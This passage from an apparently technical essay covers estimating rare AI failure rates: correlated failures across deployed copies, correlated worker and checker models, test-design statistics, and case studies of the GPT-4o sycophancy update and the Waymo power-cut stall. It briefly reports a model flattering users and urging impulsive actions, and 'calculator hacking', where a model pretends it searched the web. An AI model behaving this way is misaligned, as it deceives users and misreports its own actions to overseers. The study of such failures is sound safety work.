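The share of copies that fail rises with p, so using a 95% upper bound for p gives a 95% upper bound on the number of failures on the worst day in 1,000, provided that ρ and the rest of the model are right.

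A developer who assumes a common factor in deployment must also account for it in the test. In the running example, accounting for a factor with ρ = 0.12 in the test raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.47%, and raises the number of failures on the worst day in 1,000 from 157 to about 520. Counting each of the 300 scenarios only once gives a bound of 2.78% and about 1,840 failures on that day.

The ρ in this calculation should cover only what changes from day to day, such as the state of the tools or the news that users ask about. The weights are the same every day. They help determine how much the copies' failure rate rises on a bad day, but a flaw that causes failures at a steady rate raises every day's count equally.

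### Why a quiet period is weak evidence

Suppose an operator sees no failures among the 10,000 tasks on the first day. If the copies are independent, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce a day without failures about once in 22,000 days, so the operator can be confident that the rate is lower. At ρ = 0.5, the same failure rate would produce a day without failures 69% of the time, so seeing one is hardly any evidence that the rate is lower.

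Even if the common factor took a new, independent value every day, copies with that failure rate and correlation would go a whole week without a failure about 8% of the time.

At ρ = 0.12, one day without failures gives a 95% bound of nearly 0.2% on the average failure rate, compared with 0.03% for independent copies.

### When the number of simultaneous failures matters most

For some harms, only the total number of failures matters. If each failure is a wrong refund that costs $20 to correct, ten failures a day for a year cost about as much as 3,650 failures on one day.

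The count on a single day matters more when the operator can handle only a limited number of failures. Suppose its staff can repair 100 deleted records a day before customers notice. Copies that fail independently with p = 0.1% would practically never exceed that limit. If their failures were correlated with ρ = 0.12, they would exceed it about one day in 230, and with ρ = 0.5, about one day in 49.

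Correlation also matters when copies check one another. A worker and a checker that each fail once in 1,000 tasks would both fail on the same task once in a million tasks if their failures were independent. With the ρ of 0.42 estimated earlier, both would fail about once in 30,000 tasks.

Adding more layers of checking doesn't necessarily solve this. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with a set of safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all of them fail. Ten independent safeguards of the weaker kind would all fail together once in ten billion times. In the Vasicek model, they would all fail together roughly once in a million times with ρ = 0.12, and about once in 620 with ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, the ten weak safeguards would be only about six times better than the single strong one.

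### How far the answer depends on the normal distribution

The formula assumes that the common factor follows a normal distribution, and it uses the extreme end of that distribution, where there is the least data. Other distributions with the same p and ρ can give much higher estimates.

A common alternative, the Student model, multiplies every copy's score by a second shared random number, so on some days all the scores are more extreme and many more of them fall below the threshold. Lower values of a setting called the degrees of freedom make such days more common. The threshold is adjusted to keep the average failure rate the same.

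| Model, with p = 0.1% | Failures among 10,000 copies, worst day in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Beta, same failure correlation as the normal model | about 120 |
| Normal, ρ = 0.12 | 157 |
| Student, ρ = 0.12, 10 degrees of freedom | about 780 |
| Student, ρ = 0.12, 4 degrees of freedom | about 1,600 |

Replacing the normal distribution with a Student one can therefore matter more than raising ρ from 0.12 to 0.5.

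The beta distribution gives the lowest number here, although it gave a higher bound than the normal model after a clean test. A distribution can be conservative for very good conditions but not for very bad ones, so the developer should check both.

Siburg (2026), in *Dependence measures as spectral risk measures*, found a similar gap for loans. With a default probability of 1%, the loss that a large portfolio exceeds in one year in 1,000 was 14.6% in a normal model with ρ = 0.2 and 42.7% in a Student model. Siburg matched the two models on a different measure of dependence, Chatterjee's rank correlation, so their ρ may have differed. Even so, the result shows the risk of summarising dependence in one number. In Siburg's simulations, telling a normal model from a Student one took a few thousand observations and a measure focused on the extremes, and few developers will have tested a model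 in that many separate settings.

The choice of distribution matters most for rare failures. *The Underlying Dynamics of Credit Correlations* (2010) compares four models that all have a latent correlation of 0.3. As failures become rarer, the failure correlation shrinks towards zero in the normal model but levels off above zero in the Student model. In a model where the common factor has a fatter bad tail than the borrowers' own noise, the failure correlation should approach 1 for very rare failures. Such a model could describe an AI model whose ordinary mistakes are scattered but whose worst failure has a single shared trigger, like the programs that all contained the same geometrical mistake.

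In *Copulas and credit models*, Frey, McNeil and Nyfeler warned banks that models of this type can carry considerable model risk. A developer could reasonably report both a normal and a Student figure, and treat the normal one as the optimistic end. If the operator could not tolerate all the copies failing at once, it should plan for that case directly instead of relying on a percentile.

### Adding agents does not remove a shared risk

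The formula for the bad day doesn't include the number of copies, so at ρ = 0.12 the share that fails on the worst day in 1,000 is 1.57% for ten million copies, the same as for 10,000. If the copies were independent, that share would drop from 0.21% with 10,000 copies to 0.103% with ten million, close to the average of 0.1%.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for a fleet of AI agents that share a foundation model. In their theorem, each agent's harm is the sum of a common shock, which hits either the whole fleet or none of it, and a term of its own. The agents' own terms are independent of the shock and of one another, and all have the same distribution with a finite variance. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which here is the fleet's average harm per agent in the worst 5% of periods.

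In their example, the shock has a 3% chance of striking in each period and adds 1 unit of harm per agent, while the agents' own terms average 0.15. Average harm per agent is therefore 0.18. In a very large fleet, the agents' own terms average out to 0.15, but the shock doesn't average out. The periods with a shock all fall within the worst 5% and make up three-fifths of it, so expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding more agents can't lower it further, whereas without the shock it would fall to 0.15.

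Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. They acknowledge that the chance of a shock is the hardest number to estimate, because an operator may have only ever seen one fleet-wide event, or none. The theorem therefore supports the claim that adding more agents of the same kind doesn't reduce a shared risk, but it can't be used to estimate how large that risk is.

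Using different models would weaken the shared shock, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that this may not be enough if the agents react to one another. Their second theorem covers agents that share no model, prompt or tool but copy their peers' behaviour more when conditions are bad. With illustrative numbers again, average harm is 0.17 and expected shortfall is 0.29, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee call the key assumption, that AI agents defer to one another more under stress, a conjecture because no experiment has tested it.

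The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem across the economy. A few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can cause failures in several sectors at once. Even models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts the same for AI agents if a few similar models power most of them. Neither report gives a value for ρ. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, noted that no established methods existed for modelling the impact of such single points of failure.

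### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One example of a common factor is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

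The common factor here was the update, which changed the behaviour of every copy that received it. In OpenAI's tests before release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later said that decision was wrong.

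None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, so their sensitivity to it was close to zero, and more trials would not have helped. The trial with real users had the right weights and realistic requests, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and people can like sycophantic answers.

A suitable test could have been quite small. If 1% of conversations contained sycophantic answers, a reliable grader reading 300 independent conversations would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one such answer. Comparing the rate with the previous version's would then have shown whether the update had increased it. The test would have needed the complete update, because OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

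### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's self-driving cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. But so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still at junctions.

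Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. There were few problems until about 5 pm, when requests rose well above their usual volume, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says ordinary traffic, rather than dark signals, caused some of the stops, so dividing 1,593 by the number of cars would not give a failure rate.

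The consequences depended more on when the cars stopped than on how many stopped. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stopped Waymo car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The event that stopped the cars had also raised the number of emergency calls by about 40%.

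Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car followed a cautious rule that worked as long as few cars needed help at once. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That is one for every 12 cars that entered the affected area, and Waymo also had cars in other cities.

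More tests of single cars at dark signals could not have revealed the problem, because the cars would nearly always have crossed safely, and Waymo had found its confirmation procedure effective in smaller power cuts. Waymo needed to estimate how many requests for help a large power cut would produce and compare that with how many its staff could answer. It knew how many cars and staff it had, and it could have used the smaller power cuts to estimate how often a car asks for help. A simulation of several hundred cars losing their traffic lights together would have tested the whole system.

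There had also been a warning about capacity during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls to the Waymo hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response. The agency now wants regulators to require emergency plans and joint exercises that scale with fleet size. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman and another expert, Cummings, similarly called for extra permit requirements once a fleet exceeds a certain size.

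Waymo has since built a way to send all its cars a message about a regional power cut, so that they don't need to request help at each dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also creates a new common factor, because a mistaken message could affect every car in the region at once.

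A fleet can also stop without a power cut. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Local police blamed a "system failure", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026), but the cause was still under investigation the next day. Without knowing the cause, nobody can say whether testing the cars individually would have found it.

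## Designing tests that say more when nothing fails

In the running example, the 95% bound can be anywhere from 0.10% to 2.78%, depending on how much the 3,000 runs have in common. The developer can choose a test design that makes a result with no failures stronger evidence, sometimes with little extra effort. It has to do this before the test, because afterwards it can only argue about which bound applies.

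### How far a clean result can shift belief

Kaur measures the strength of a clean test by comparing two failure rates, a worrying one (p₁) and an acceptable one (p₀). The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean test at the worrying rate divided by the chance at the acceptable rate:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^n

By Bayes' rule, a clean test multiplies the odds that the model has the worrying rate by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero almost rules out the worrying rate. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a 44% chance afterwards. With 3,000 independent trials the ratio is 0.22, and that chance falls to 18%.

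Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the ratio down to a target τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀)

Kaur's figures for an acceptable rate of half the worrying one are:

| Worrying rate | Trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
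| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How low the odds that a model is unsafe must be before release depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Release then makes sense only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100. A developer starting from even odds needs to cut them a hundredfold, while one starting from odds of 1 to 10 needs only a tenfold cut, which takes about half as many trials.

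A developer should also plan for the chance that an acceptable model fails the test. If the limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, the shortest test that can give 95% confidence has 2,995 trials, and the model must pass them all. A model with a failure rate of 0.05% would do so only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would do so 74% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures would give such models a better chance of passing.

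### The limits of longer tests

Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials. A clean test of that length can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The boundary depends on the assumed ceiling. With 700,000 trials, the boundary would fall to about one in 500,000. The acceptable rate matters less, since setting it to zero instead of half the worrying rate would only halve the boundary.

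Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items. Seven are long enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% if the harm rate is 1%, but none is long enough if the rate is 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, 73% of the time. Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability would take about 3,700 prompts per model, and the longest suite has only a 59% chance of detecting it.

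The audit uses assumed harm rates, so it describes the suites' lengths, not their quality. Two of the eight suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest measures needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

The likelihood ratio depends on how differently safe and unsafe models perform in the test, so a test that separates them better can provide more evidence than a longer one. Suppose a team of testers would make an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single attempt without a failure favours the safe model by 9 to 1. With a fixed set of prompts on which the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reach the same ratio.

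The strength of the evidence from clean attempts also depends on how often the testers can make safe models fail. If they made unsafe models fail in 90% of attempts and safe ones in 85%, five clean attempts would favour the model being safe by only 7.6 to 1. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and developers rarely publish the real ones. To estimate the rate for unsafe models, developers need to run the procedure on a model they know to be unsafe.

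A trial here is the team's whole attempt. If testers send 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, they have run one trial. To run another, they would have to start again with a different tester or random seed.

All these calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent. If 520 trials share a common factor with ρ = 0.12, a model with a 1% average failure rate would pass all of them 13% of the time, instead of 0.5%. A clean result would then favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by only about 2 to 1, instead of 14 to 1.

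### Forecasting from each query's failure probability

Counting failures wastes information, because a query that makes the model fail once in 10,000 runs and a query that never does will usually both show zero failures. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to any given text, so they mostly did this without sampling answers, by computing the probability of one specific bad answer to each query.

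They then forecast the worst query's probability in a much larger set of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that each time the number of queries rises tenfold, −ln of the largest probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor.

Suppose that, of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have failure probabilities above one in a million and the top 0.1% above one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the second is two-thirds of the first. Multiplying by two-thirds again for each tenfold increase in queries gives 6.1 for 10,000 queries, or a probability of 0.2%, and 4.1 for 100,000 queries, or 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten largest probabilities instead of two points.

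They tested the method by using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been much further off. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries.

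In a smaller experiment that sampled real answers, the average error was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. But that experiment took at least 100 answers per query, and the developer in the running example has only ten runs per scenario.

The forecasts assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes.

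### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by sampling from a different source in which the event is common, then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a modified version of the tested model that fails much more often. For each answer, they calculate a weight w, the probability that the original model would give that answer divided by the probability that the modified one would. With h = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is:

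failure probability ≈ (1/k) × Σ wᵢ × hᵢ

Suppose the modified model fails in 50 of 500 runs, and the original model is a thousandth as likely as the modified one to give each of those 50 answers. Each failure then counts as 0.001, and the original's estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In 500 ordinary runs, the original would probably not have failed.

Angell and colleagues report that they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Across tests of misuse and misalignment, their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer runs. However, the estimates of the rarest probabilities are hard to check, because the reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary runs per query, in which a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would occur only about once.

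The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader. It can also underestimate the failure rate without any sign of a problem. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the modified one almost never does, a few hundred samples will probably not include that kind of failure.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) also use a second version of the model in which failures are common, but they blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure the failure rate for blends that fail fairly often and extrapolate to the original model. On their test model, Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original's share of the blend rose. If the rate were 10% at a share of 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line to a share of 1 would give 0.001% for the original.

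Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that had produced no failures in 100 runs and tried to predict which would produce at least one in 100,000. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. But the comparison scored how well each method ranked the prompts, which is easier than getting the rates right. They also warn that the straight line they extrapolate along may not hold elsewhere. The extrapolated rate will be too high if the line bends downwards near the original model, and too low if it flattens out.

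Some methods need no second model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, and at intervals they shift their remaining runs towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in a failure. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling.

### When testers can see only the answers

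An outside tester usually has no access to a model's weights or output probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case, which splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. The paper mainly studies answers that run far too long.

In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 random prompts and found the length that a tenth of the answers exceeded, which was 878 tokens (pieces of words). They then sampled new prompts whose answers were at least that long, and again found the length that a tenth exceeded. After three such steps the cut-off was 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the answers beyond it reached the target of 20,000. Multiplying the steps gives the probability:

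0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced only about one such answer.

The method needs a measure of how close each answer comes to failing. Length is one such measure, but a customer's data is either deleted or not, so the developer of the database assistant would need to score near misses, such as preparing a deletion and then cancelling it. The steps would lead to real deletions only if those near misses usually came before them.

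Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against ordinary sampling and found close agreement, but they do not claim the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. Their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and generating the strings differently changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. They therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in deployment.

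### How far to trust the estimates

These methods would be most useful for very rare failures, but those estimates are also the hardest to check, because checking an estimate of one in a million takes millions of ordinary runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls constructing realistic, rare and verifiable test events "an entire research topic of its own". It relies mostly on an artificial event, the appearance of a chosen token, because that event's true probability is easier to verify.

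Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which leaves the same problem as a test with no failures. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased and usually scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that tended to overestimate could score better.

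For a release decision, underestimates are usually worse than overestimates, so a developer may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate. But a method that overestimates on average doesn't necessarily give an upper bound. Efficiency alone doesn't give any of these estimates a guaranteed confidence level, unlike the 3/n bound after independent trials with no failures.

### Conditions that nobody sampled

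Importance sampling and blending estimate the failure probability for given queries, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts extend to more queries of the same kind. If all of this is done in one setting, even a perfect estimate gives only G, the conditional failure rate in that setting.

The Vasicek model shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Only 5% of draws of the common factor are luckier than s = 1.645. Putting that value into the formula for G and solving for p gives a 95% bound on the average failure rate:

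bound = Φ(√(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(G) + 1.645 × √ρ)

If a developer knew that G was exactly one in 10,000 and ρ was 0.12, the bound on the average would be 0.18%, or 18 times G. This is lower than the 0.47% bound from 3,000 clean trials in one setting, but no more work in that setting could lower it further. Measuring G in five independent settings and getting values centred on one in 10,000 would lower the bound to about 0.06%.

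A small change in conditions can greatly change a model's failure rate. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, some failure probabilities changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. Even a very precise estimate for the original wording would not have predicted the failure rate for the new one.

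They also used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But because they split the requests at random, many in the second group were probably rewordings of requests in the first. The result supports forecasting to more requests of the same kind, but not to new kinds.

### Using real conversations as the sample

Sampling from real use covers its conditions more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after the new model's release.

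The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A detector also classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

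The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Simulating more conversations would not have helped, because every simulated reply shared the same environment.

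The study also gives rare direct evidence that failure rates change over time. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions and other adjustments may explain some of this variation, but users experience those changes too. A developer who tests in only one week could miss it.

For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers set a detection threshold in advance. With about 700,000 real conversations, they could rule out any new kind occurring in more than 0.00286% of replies. This limit is higher than the 0.0004% the rule of three would give because they required at least ten occurrences for detection and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. They also assumed that their audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times. The audit found no new kinds for GPT-5.4.

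Even this many conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for their true frequency, as importance sampling does for answers. This requires knowing which conversations are risky and how common they are. Old conversations also can't show how a model will behave with a tool that didn't exist at the time.

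### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the developer can afford 3,000 runs. It has to divide them among settings, scenarios and repeated runs. Leaving out interactions between these sources of variation, the variance of an estimated failure rate is roughly:

variance between settings / number of settings + variance between scenarios / number of scenarios + random variation / total number of runs

Repeating a scenario reduces only the last term. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a similar result for a different statistic. For a fixed number of responses, one response per prompt gives the lowest variance, as long as new prompts require no extra resources.

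*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares ways to use a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls on new questions and then, when those ran out, on new wordings of the instructions. In simulations, the usual confidence intervals became less reliable as the number of questions grew, because the error from a shared choice of wording or grader didn't shrink.

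New scenarios cost money to write, which affects how many times each one should be run. After a clean test, ten runs of a scenario count as 2.93 trials if r is 0.5, and the same formula gives the number of runs per scenario that yields the most effective trials for the money. That number is four if writing a scenario costs as much as five runs, ten if it costs as much as 20 runs, and 32 if it costs as much as 100. The ten runs in the running example may therefore have been a sensible choice within a single setting.

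Settings usually matter more. The table gives 95% bounds on the failure rate after 3,000 runs without a failure, with r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.12. Each setting is an independent draw of the common factor, and each scenario appears in only one setting.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Settings | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.47% |
| 300 | 10 | 10 | 0.42% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.16% |
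| 3,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.13% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 30 | 0.11% |

Dividing the 300 existing scenarios among ten settings lowers the bound slightly more than writing 2,700 new ones and running all 3,000 in one setting. With 3,000 scenarios, five settings provide most of the possible reduction, since even 3,000 settings would lower the bound only to 0.10%. A higher ρ would make additional settings more valuable.

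For the database assistant, a new setting might be another week, another version of the database software or differently worded standing instructions, as long as it changes something that could make the copies fail together. Changing the settings won't reveal a flaw that never shows in tests.

The developer should also spend part of the budget on checking the grader. When Messing analysed the ratings in a safety benchmark, the choice of grader model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the grading instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three graders raised the cost to 120 times the original for only another 5% reduction.

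Before the main test, the developer could use 300 of its 3,000 runs to test an earlier model that sometimes deletes data, spreading those runs over several settings. Human review of the runs would show how many deletions the grader misses, and the pattern of failures would give rough estimates of r and ρ, which a test with no failures can't provide. If trials are independent, leaving 2,700 runs for the new model would raise the bound on its failure rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.
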